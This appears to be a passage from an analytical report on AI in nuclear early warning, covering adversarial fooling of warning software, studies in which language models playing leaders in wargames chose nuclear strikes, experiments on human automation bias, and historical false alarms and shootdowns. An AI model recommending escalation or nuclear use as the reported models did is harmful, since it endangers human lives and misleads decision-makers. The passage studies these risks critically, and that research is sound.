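Researchers have shown that a machine-learning program for recognizing images can give a wrong answer when a photograph is changed too slightly for a person to notice. An attacker who knew how a machine-learning warning program worked might look for similar ways to fool it. Shaping the heat from a rocket is much harder than editing a photograph, though, so false data inserted through a hacked network seems the more practical threat. An attacker could use either method to hide a real attack or to fake one.

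### Better warning as a way to gain time

AI might give leaders more time, as Hays suggests, whereas in the argument from speed it is mainly something they would fall back on when time runs out.

In the intercontinental example, a glider leaves the president about three minutes less to decide. If better software cut assessment, communication and execution from twenty minutes to seventeen, the president would regain those three minutes.

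The gain could matter more to an interceptor crew, which has a regional glider in radar view for only four or five minutes. If the crew needed a minute to compare tracks by hand and software needed five seconds, the crew would gain 55 seconds. Software that could find a faint glider in satellite data might help even more by starting the warning before the radar could detect it.

Good warning can also reduce the need for a quick decision. A president confident that only three missiles were coming, and that none could reach the silos, would have much less reason to launch before they landed. Dismissing a false alarm in the first minute would spare the president the decision.

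Saving minutes does not automatically give people longer to think, because an organisation can use them to act sooner. DIU says it wants to "close the kill chains", military jargon for completing the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That is a sensible aim for an interceptor crew, but it does not add time for thought, and neither does faster data if people cannot absorb it. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information and speed up escalation in a crisis.

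The argument that AI gives commanders more time seems sound where software takes over routine work and commanders reserve the minutes saved for deliberation. It fails if rivals each use AI to act before the other. Which of these happens would depend more on procedures than on algorithms.

### Asking a language model what to do

A decision-support system might recommend a response as well as describe the attack. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write such recommendations in fluent prose. In *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, Jacobs quotes Tong Zhao of Princeton University as saying that very short timelines may give military planners "stronger incentives to rely on AI". Zhao also says that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is uncertain how far they use it to support real decisions.

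Researchers have tested what such models recommend by putting them in invented crises. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). In it, five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, played military or foreign-policy decision-makers, while another model described the consequences of their choices. The five could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All of them escalated at first. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose extremely violent actions, including nuclear strikes. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the study is now mainly of historical interest.

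In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three later models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at once, and random accidents sometimes made an action more extreme than the model had chosen. The opponent did not know that these were accidents.

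At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played forty turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear step, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

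Press accounts of these results differ. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the 95% figure for threats, and Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives about 75% for the use of tactical weapons. Payne's paper reports that the two sides signalled nuclear threats in 95% of games and that at least one side used tactical weapons in 95%. The 75% is probably an average of the three models' rates, which were 86%, 79% and 64%. The simulation's accident rule produced the unintended escalations that occurred in 86% of games, though Jacobs treats them as the models' mistakes.

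GPT-5.2's behaviour under a deadline is the most relevant result here. In games without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost to both rival models. When the scenario set a final turn, it used them in every game and won 75% of its games. The model could reason for as long as before, but a losing position became final at the deadline. This resembles the position of a president who must launch silo-based missiles or lose them. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

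The rules of the game also encouraged escalation. On each turn, the side that had escalated further generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk. A model that played to win would use nuclear weapons more readily than a real leader whose cities were at risk. Payne also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and Live Science reported that the study had not yet been peer-reviewed.

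### Why the results differ so much

A much larger test produced different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model had to choose among no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

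Each model chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of these answers and nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference need not be bias, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

The models were also inconsistent. Each model answered every question five times, with the options in a new random order each time. In the escalation scenarios, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options across its five answers. Part of this inconsistency comes from a setting that lets models vary their wording and choices. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable, but repeatable advice can still be bad. Gemini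 was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

Small changes in the instructions can matter even more. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models for the last move in a board game between a nuclear power and an opponent that could not retaliate. In a version where the nuclear power was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched a nuclear strike in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the English figure to 93%. With an instruction to reason in Japanese about the same English prompt, the figure was 37%.

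Touchent deliberately left civilians and morality out of the prompt, and used the board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear strikes. The launch rates are therefore weak evidence about real crises, but they show that a sentence that seems harmless to its writer can change the recommendation.

All three studies from 2026 tested GPT-5.2, with wildly different results:

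| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Choose one of five responses to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | Lead a country until a set final turn | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Make one final move, with no possible retaliation | 93% to 100% of runs |

The percentages are not strictly comparable, because a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. But they differ too much for any one of them to be quoted as the model's general tendency. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), which reports a separate wargame with AI players leading two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, argues that the source of such escalation is still unknown. Payne suggests several possible causes, including Cold War writings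 in the training data and the absence of fear. The rules and wording of each simulation may be another, and the comparison above suggests that they have a large effect.

A simulation also cannot establish what a working military system would do with its own instructions, data and safeguards, or whether a leader would follow that system's advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US-China wargame without nuclear options, and found that the models could be more aggressive.

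The multiple-choice questions also left out the option of asking for more information, which may be the best response to a doubtful warning. None of the three 2026 studies tested whether a model could use satellite and radar data to tell if an attack was under way. They tested the advice a leader might get once the facts of a crisis were settled, but in a missile attack the leader would have to act before then.

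## Why people under pressure follow a machine, and when they do not

The argument from speed rests on the assumption that people with only minutes to act will follow an AI system without checking it. Researchers can test part of this assumption by giving people machine advice, some of it wrong, and counting how often they follow it. The results are mixed. Members of the public have followed bad advice fairly often, and military cadets less often. Israeli soldiers were warier of information from a machine than from a human officer.

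### Reliance, trust and dependence

A warning officer who sees an alert for four gliders, with a confidence score of 92%, relies on the system if she reports an attack without checking the alert against anything else. Reliance is a behaviour, and it may be her best option if the system is right much more often than she is and she has thirty seconds to decide.

Trust is an attitude, in this case an operator's belief that the system works as it should. She might trust the system but check it anyway, or distrust it but report the alert because her orders require her to.

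An officer depends on a system when she has no alternative to it, either because there is no other source of information or because she has lost the skill to interpret the sensor data herself. Stanford FSI's *Who Holds the Reins?* calls people "cognitively dependent" when they leave it to machines to acquire, store, manipulate and retrieve information. An officer who relied on the system without depending on it could still do the job if it failed, only more slowly.

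Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. Psychologists divide the resulting errors into two types. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by reporting an attack because of a false alert. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alert, even though other evidence pointed to an attack. Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, rejecting automated advice that is better than one's own judgment.

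These definitions compare what people do with how accurate the system is, so frequent reliance is not in itself evidence of automation bias. A simple case shows why. An officer and a system each answer a yes-or-no question. Their mistakes are independent, and each is as likely to err in one direction as in the other. If the system is right with probability p and the officer with probability q, then the chance that the system is right when they disagree is

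p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

Suppose the system is right 80% of the time and the officer, given time to study the data, is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the system is right only 31% of the time, so she should keep her own answer. If she has only a few seconds and her accuracy drops to 60%, the system is right in 73% of disagreements, and she should accept its answer even though the system has not improved.

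Pressure can therefore make it reasonable to rely more on a machine. But the officer has to know roughly how accurate the system is, and nobody knows this for a nuclear attack. The formula also leaves out how rare real attacks are, and that rarity makes any alert less convincing.

If an assessment takes four minutes to check and the decision is due in two, anyone who acts on the assessment is relying on it, whatever their psychology. The hypothetical officer described earlier, who had no time to do anything but approve a strike, was in this position. But a person who cannot check a warning can still decline to act on it, and whether people in that position tend to follow the machine or hold back is a question about behaviour.

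### Why people defer to machines

The simplest reason people follow a machine is that checking it takes effort. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a paper for the Australian Army by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, describes the human mind as a "cognitive miser" that looks for the easiest way to solve a problem. An operator can accept an alert in a moment, but checking it means finding other data, making sense of them and perhaps arguing with a colleague while the missile approaches.

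A good record also makes people less vigilant, so they can be less likely to catch a better system's rare mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Someone who has checked hundreds of alerts and found them all correct will reasonably conclude that checking is mostly a waste of time.

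Every alarm of a nuclear missile attack has so far been false, so experience gives officers good reason to doubt alarms. It gives them much more reason to trust the system when it reports no attack, because those reports have been correct for decades. A long record therefore seems more likely to cause errors of omission, in which officers miss an attack the system did not report, than to make them believe a false alarm. Interceptor crews in a regional war, however, regularly see real missiles and may learn that alarms are usually right.

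Loss of skill is slower. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues focus on "moral deskilling", in which people who leave ethical judgments to a machine gradually lose the ability to make them. The same could happen to an officer's ability to read raw radar data. A crisis would reveal the loss too late for her to relearn the skill, and she would have to depend on the machine.

Fear of blame can also lead people to follow the machine. An officer who overrides a correct alert has made an obvious personal mistake. If she follows a false one, she can blame the system, its developers and the commanders who bought it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this "moral buffering" and describe it as a way people protect themselves from guilt, often without realising it.

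But blame does not always encourage people to follow a machine. Kahn and colleagues also cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than equally harmful action. Overriding the system may feel like the more drastic step to an officer who only has to pass on an alert, whereas for a president the drastic step would be to launch nuclear weapons in response to a false alarm.

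On the conference call that follows a missile warning, junior officers may hesitate to contradict a commander who has just reported high confidence. The psychologist Irving Janis called the tendency of close-knit groups to suppress doubts for the sake of agreement "groupthink". AI could make this harder to detect. If five advisers agree because they have all looked at the same program's output, the president may mistake that output for five independent opinions, just as two sensors that share the same software can seem to confirm each other independently.

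Finally, an organisation may tell its staff to follow the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if standard procedures demand more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior people who wrote them, not with a biased operator. An officer could follow such a rule while privately thinking the system was wrong, and experiments on individuals would miss this kind of reliance.

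### Nine countries, ten aircraft

These mechanisms are plausible, but they do not show how often people defer. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on the subject in a military setting. They tested about 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia. The Chinese and Russian samples represented only city dwellers.

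Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy. They first did five practice rounds with no time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then did ten real rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

After each answer, most participants received advice from what the researchers called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training. In fact, they had scripted the advice and decided at random whether it would be right or wrong. Participants could then keep or change their answer. In some rounds, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

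Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their knowledge of AI and experience using it. The statistical model's estimated rates were 20% for people with the least AI background, 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

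Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. This is roughly what people should do under the formula above, because those who are usually wrong have more to gain from advice.

However, changing an answer is a poor measure of automation bias because it includes people who correct a mistake. The average participant identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely more than the 2.5 expected from tossing a coin. People who are mostly guessing have little reason to keep their first answer, and it is reasonable for them to take advice from a supposedly well-tested system.

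### Cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the results with those of 702 participants in the nine-country experiment who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were better at the task from the start, correctly identifying 77% of the practice aircraft, compared with 52% for the public.

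The researchers measured automation bias by counting how often people switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong. They used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer by comparing the picture with a guide.

| What participants did | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, as a share of all rounds with advice from an AI or a human | 14% | 23% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
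| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the AI was right, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper's text also gives overall switching rates of 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the public, with no explanation of how these differ from the 14% and 23% in its tables. The table figures are safer to quote because they are clearly defined. In both sets, the cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public.

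The figures of 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often the AI misled people, because its advice was correct in about half of the rounds they cover. The adjusted figures of 8.3% and 18.2% cover only rounds with wrong advice and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. Even these probably slightly understate people's willingness to follow bad advice, because some participants had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and had nothing to change.

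Kahn and colleagues label the last row of the table "algorithm aversion" and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. Their numbers do not seem to support this. Cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it should have been right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 rejections of correct advice. If all were real, cadets would have rejected it almost nine times out of ten. But people who can identify 77% of the aircraft by themselves will usually have chosen the correct answer before the AI gives it. The 229 "rejections" therefore probably include many rounds in which the cadet and the AI had given the same answer.

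Rejecting this AI's advice also does not fit the definition of algorithm aversion well, because the term means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgment. The AI was right only half the time, much less often than the average cadet, so a cadet who ignored it altogether would have done well. The participants could not know this, because the researchers sometimes told them that the AI had undergone extensive testing.

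The more reliable finding is that wrong advice misled the cadets about half as often as the public. The reason is less clear. Practice scores and AI background did not significantly predict who would follow wrong advice, and the gap between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for both. The cadets also trusted AI about as much as the public did, scoring 0.61 on a trust scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for the public.

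Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, since the researchers did not train anyone. They compared Americans tested in 2025 with people from nine countries tested in 2022, and the cadets were 72% male, compared with 43% of the public sample. Only 45% of invited cadets completed the survey. Horowitz himself told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

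The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested, while the young people in the public sample hardly responded to the description. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, though Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of good judgment, which it would be in ordinary life. People who respond sensibly to a claim about reliability still depend on whoever makes the claim to be accurate. Officers who received the Pentagon's planned "confidence-scored alerts" would depend on the accuracy of the scores in the same way.

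### Soldiers who preferred human advice

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger military study published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, produced a different result. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close copy of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

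*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no evidence of automation bias. He argues that legal scholars have repeated the claim that soldiers will rubber-stamp AI recommendations so often that it risks becoming conventional wisdom without proper evidence.

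This is a serious objection to the third premise. The participants were military personnel, and the task was much closer to a real military decision than identifying drawings of aircraft. Shereshevsky also notes that earlier research found people reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes were high, and the stakes would be high in any missile attack.

The result has its own limits, some of which he acknowledges. It shows that people preferred one source of advice to the other, but not that they would have noticed a wrong recommendation from either. If participants had approved nearly every strike that human officers recommended and slightly fewer of those the AI recommended, they would have shown aversion to the AI and still have checked very little.

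The effect of extra detail suggests that many participants objected to the lack of reasons rather than to the machine itself. An officer with only a minute to decide might not have time to read the reasons, so she might remain suspicious of the system and refuse to act. Or she might see a screen full of supporting data, assume it was sound, and approve.

The consequences of refusing also differ. In the Israeli scenarios, a participant who rejected the advice avoided killing people but risked losing a target, whereas an interceptor crew that rejects a correct alert may die. The Israeli finding therefore seems more relevant to whether leaders would approve a retaliatory strike than to whether crews would fire interceptors.

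Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found neither bias nor aversion. They showed Australian cadets, 54 in the first round and 27 in the second, short films in which a stranger approached or walked past a soldier on a reconnaissance mission. The cadets played a gunner 500 metres away and decided whether to shoot. The stranger wore civilian clothes and carried a camera in some films, and wore a uniform or carried a rifle in others. Some films had labels like those an AI system would add, and some of these labels were deliberately false.

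The labels made no significant difference to the cadets' choices. The researchers think this was because the situations were simple and the cadets trusted their own eyes. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. It is also weak evidence about missile warning, where an officer sees only what her instruments display and cannot check the label against the missile itself.

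### Reports from Gaza

Evidence from an actual war is harder to interpret. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, journalists have reported that Israeli personnel spent less than a minute checking some targets that AI systems had suggested. RUSI, a London defence think tank, suspects a mixture of automation bias, pressure to approve many targets, and fatigue. The Israeli military replied that the system only helped analysts manage intelligence.

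Kahn and colleagues doubt the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide. They think the military's use of Lavender, one of these systems, reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the operators may have been following a policy, and we can learn little about their psychology from their behaviour.

The dispute at least points to a kind of pressure that these experiments leave out. Shereshevsky gives the example of a military whose analysts used to find 100 lawful targets a year and whose AI system now finds 50 a day. A team that once had more than three days for each target would have less than half an hour, even if it worked around the clock. The pressure comes from having more recommendations than people can check and commanders who want to use them, rather than from an incoming missile.

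A large missile attack could have the same effect on an air-defence crew. The crew might have a minute for checking if one missile were incoming, but only a second for each if 60 arrived together. Soldiers who would reject an AI recommendation if it were the only one might stop checking when there were dozens on the screen.

### Does a shorter deadline increase reliance?

None of these experiments isolates the effect of time pressure, which is the effect most important to the argument from speed. The nine-country experiment comes closest. In its harder rounds, participants were 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice and 4.1 points more likely after human advice.

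This is a small increase on an average of 23%. The harder rounds gave participants less time, but they also obscured the aircraft more and always came after the easier rounds, when participants might have been tired or less interested. The effect was no larger for AI than for human advice, which suggests that people rely more on any available adviser when a task gets harder and gives no sign that pressure makes them especially deferential to machines.

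Horowitz and Kahn expected time limits to increase automation bias, but they did not set out to test this. They thought earlier research had firmly established the effects of time limits and difficulty. That is a reason to take the premise seriously, but it does not establish how large the effect would be among trained officers using a warning system.

A better test would show everyone the same data and the same advice, and vary only the time they had to respond. The adviser would be right more often than the participants, but not always, so that they would lose points by always following it or always rejecting it. The clock would also keep running after the advice arrived, because in a missile attack, deciding whether to believe the advice uses up some of the few minutes available. In the aircraft experiments, the stated limit of 7 or 10 seconds applied to identifying the aircraft, and the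 researchers did not describe a separate deadline for deciding whether to believe the adviser.

Such a test would also need to vary how long the advice took to check, because the time available matters only relative to the time the task requires. A president would have longer than a cadet, but that is not reassuring, since seven minutes may be far too little to decide whether a country is under nuclear attack, even if seven seconds may be ample to compare the shape of a wing with a diagram.

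Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that last-minute human intervention is the least reliable way to correct an algorithm's errors, because by then time is short and information incomplete. The claim is plausible and fits the mechanisms described above, but these experiments neither confirm nor refute it. They do show that some people overrule wrong advice within a short task when they can see the evidence for themselves.

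### From an aircraft quiz to a president

The aircraft experiments measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture. Kahn and colleagues left out the harder rounds because an important feature of the aircraft was completely hidden. Those rounds are closer to the situation of a president on a conference call, who would rarely be able to examine the radar data and would have to decide whom to believe.

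A president would also probably hear the AI's assessment from a person. In the nine-country experiment, people followed the well-trained human analyst more often than any other adviser, and the Israeli participants also preferred human officers. If a general reported an AI system's conclusion as the considered view of the warning team, the president might accept it without the suspicion that people seem to have towards machines. None of these experiments tested machine advice relayed by a person, although this may be the most likely way for AI to influence a nuclear decision.

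Experiments cannot reproduce the stakes of a real attack. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in their course. The Israeli results suggest that leaders might become more sceptical of a machine as the potential death toll rises. But a president who also feared losing the country's silo-based missiles would risk a great deal by either trusting or doubting the machine, and no experiment can establish which fear would have more influence on the decision.

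A president also cannot learn from repetition. The participants in the aircraft experiments had five practice rounds with feedback and then made ten decisions. A president might have taken part in exercises but would have no experience of a real nuclear attack, and would not find out whether the warning was true until it was too late to change the decision. The vigilance problem should therefore affect the president less than the officers who use the system every day, though their habits could still determine what the president hears.

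The evidence supports a much weaker claim than the third premise. Some people follow wrong advice from a machine even when they could check it, and others are more suspicious of a machine than of a person. When the AI was wrong, even people in the public sample switched to its answer in fewer than one in five rounds. The cadets' rate was lower, at 8%, but that would still be alarming for a decision that nobody could reverse.

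The premise is more convincing for interceptor crews. Like the aircraft task, their work involves repeated yes-or-no decisions with little time, and it gives them a chance to learn how often the system is right. Waiting for certainty may mean letting the missile through, so even a crew that distrusted the system might follow it. If the system were better than the crew at tracking gliders, following it would often be the right choice.

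A president who doubts a warning can wait, because submarines could still retaliate after an attack. A president who remembered this would be under less pressure to trust the machine than an interceptor crew would be.

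## Past decisions made in minutes or seconds

Outside the laboratory, officers have faced real alarms with only minutes or seconds to decide whether to believe them. The older cases involved radars, satellites and computers that followed fixed rules, not AI in the modern sense. The cases still test the third premise, because they show whether people short of time did what their machines indicated.

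### False nuclear attacks

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bombers and land-based missiles, showed an all-out Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, traces the false alarm to software for testing NORAD's computers, which had somehow sent a simulated attack to the live displays. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests, but there was no money for one. The collection calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, a distortion, though Wright (2015) gives it in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

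The military reacted at once. Missile crews went on higher alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off, without the president aboard. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation six minutes later, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. The warning radars had detected nothing either. Wright adds that relations with Moscow were calm enough for officers to be sceptical from the beginning.

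Accounts differ on how sceptical NORAD officers were. They told Senator Gary Hart that almost from the outset they had thought the warning was very probably false. According to a later National Security Archive collection, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. The officers who briefed Hart had an obvious interest in making their command look steady, so their account deserves some suspicion.

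One false alarm nearly reached President Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, wrote that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, received a call at three in the morning reporting the launch of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that Carter would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He asked for confirmation before waking Carter, and in a second call he heard that the number was 2,200. One minute before he meant to ring Carter, he learned in a third call that the other warning systems had detected no launches.

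Gates's account places the false warning of 2,200 missiles in November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date seems more likely. On that day a NORAD computer, which routinely sent messages reporting "000" missile launches, began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. This fault seems to have produced the figure of 2,200.

The June messages reported 2 and then 200 missiles from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, and the airborne command post taxied into position. Commanders took no further action because the satellites and radars again showed nothing unusual. In the US Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the incident lasted about 30 minutes. Missiles from a submarine near the coast would have landed well before it ended.

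Engineers changed the software to recognise the error if it happened again. It recurred three days later, but the new software did not immediately identify it, so bomber crews repeated their precautions. The Pentagon traced the fault to a 46-cent chip, although NORAD could not make the suspect chip fail again in tests.

In both years, people relied on the computers enough to take reversible steps, such as starting engines, but wanted other evidence before doing anything irreversible. They were more selective in their reliance than the third premise suggests. The precautions were still risky, because Soviet officers might have detected them and raised their own alert. Journalists asked the Pentagon about such a chain reaction, and an official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to Carter that the 1979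 alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

Brown expected more false alarms but assured Carter that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist, thinks this was too optimistic because officers might have launched the bombers or done something worse if the Soviet Union had tested missiles at the same moment or if there had been a crisis.

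On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre, had to judge a more convincing alarm than the American ones of 1979 and 1980. The system reported one launch from the United States and then four more, and gave the alert its highest reliability rating. The American false alarms had originated in computers while the sensors worked properly, but the Soviet satellites had detected something real, sunlight reflected from high clouds, which the software misidentified as a missile launch.

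Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. In interviews after the Cold War, he said he had decided within about five minutes and had thought the odds that the attack was real were roughly even. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Soviet ground radars could not yet have detected any missiles, so he had to decide before they could confirm or rule out an attack.

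His superiors had reasons to believe the alarm. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that since 1981 the KGB had made it a main objective not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike, and that some senior officials feared a Western first strike in 1983. Petrov rejected a high-confidence warning based on his judgment of the enemy's intentions, which no sensor could measure. The same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a small but genuine attack. He also had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might have doubted the warning too.

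### Aircraft mistaken for attackers

Air-defence crews have made worse decisions. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, about seven minutes after the airliner took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack that weekend. A year earlier, an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the *Stark*.

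The *Vincennes* carried Aegis, a system that tracks aircraft and missiles and guides the ship's own missiles towards them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) write in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that Aegis correctly identified an aircraft as civilian and climbing, while the crew reported it as military and descending.

The official US investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports most of this. The ship's recordings showed a steady climb and a transponder code of the kind airliners use. But "identified" is too strong, because crew members decided what the aircraft was. One of them reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, which he had probably picked up from a military aircraft on the ground at the same airport. The large displays did not show altitude, so somebody had to compare successive readings on a smaller screen to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

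Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the case as a bias against automation. It may be fairer to call it a misreading, since the crew apparently believed they were reporting what their equipment showed. The investigators suspected that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort the data without realising it. In either case, the crew would probably have held their fire if they had acted on the data Aegis had.

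A 1991 Navy training manual advised crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if it did not give the correct electronic response and time was short. This rule made lack of time a reason to fire, regardless of how much the crew trusted their equipment.

The Army's Patriot missile system works much like Aegis, but its crews made the opposite mistake. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The battery lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

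This is a clear error of commission, and the best evidence among these cases for the third premise. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita note that a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War and the crews' training had both encouraged them to trust the system. The training favoured rote drills over judgment and taught crews to react quickly. In a review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, blamed a series of human and machine failures, including the way the Army chose to operate the system.

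On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired missiles at US forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a counter-attack. General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force, said that the operator mistook the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors, and had ten seconds to decide.

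Iran's civil aviation authority later reported that the crew had moved the launcher and failed to realign it properly, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from the south-west when it was leaving Tehran. The operator reported the target, received no reply, and fired without the permission he needed. Canada and Ukraine rejected Iran's explanation as inadequate. The figure of ten seconds comes from the organisation that fired the missiles. If Iran's account is right, the operator relied on false data that his own crew had caused, and nobody was available to correct him.

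In all three cases, the misidentification also created the deadline. A cruise missile might force an operator to act within ten seconds, while an airliner would not, so mistaking the aircraft for a threat gave the operator a reason not to spend time checking what it was. A false warning of a hypersonic attack could put an officer in the same position. A more reliable identification system would reduce this risk, but a faster weapon would do so only if the crew used the seconds it saved to check the target.

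### Half a minute to judge a warhead

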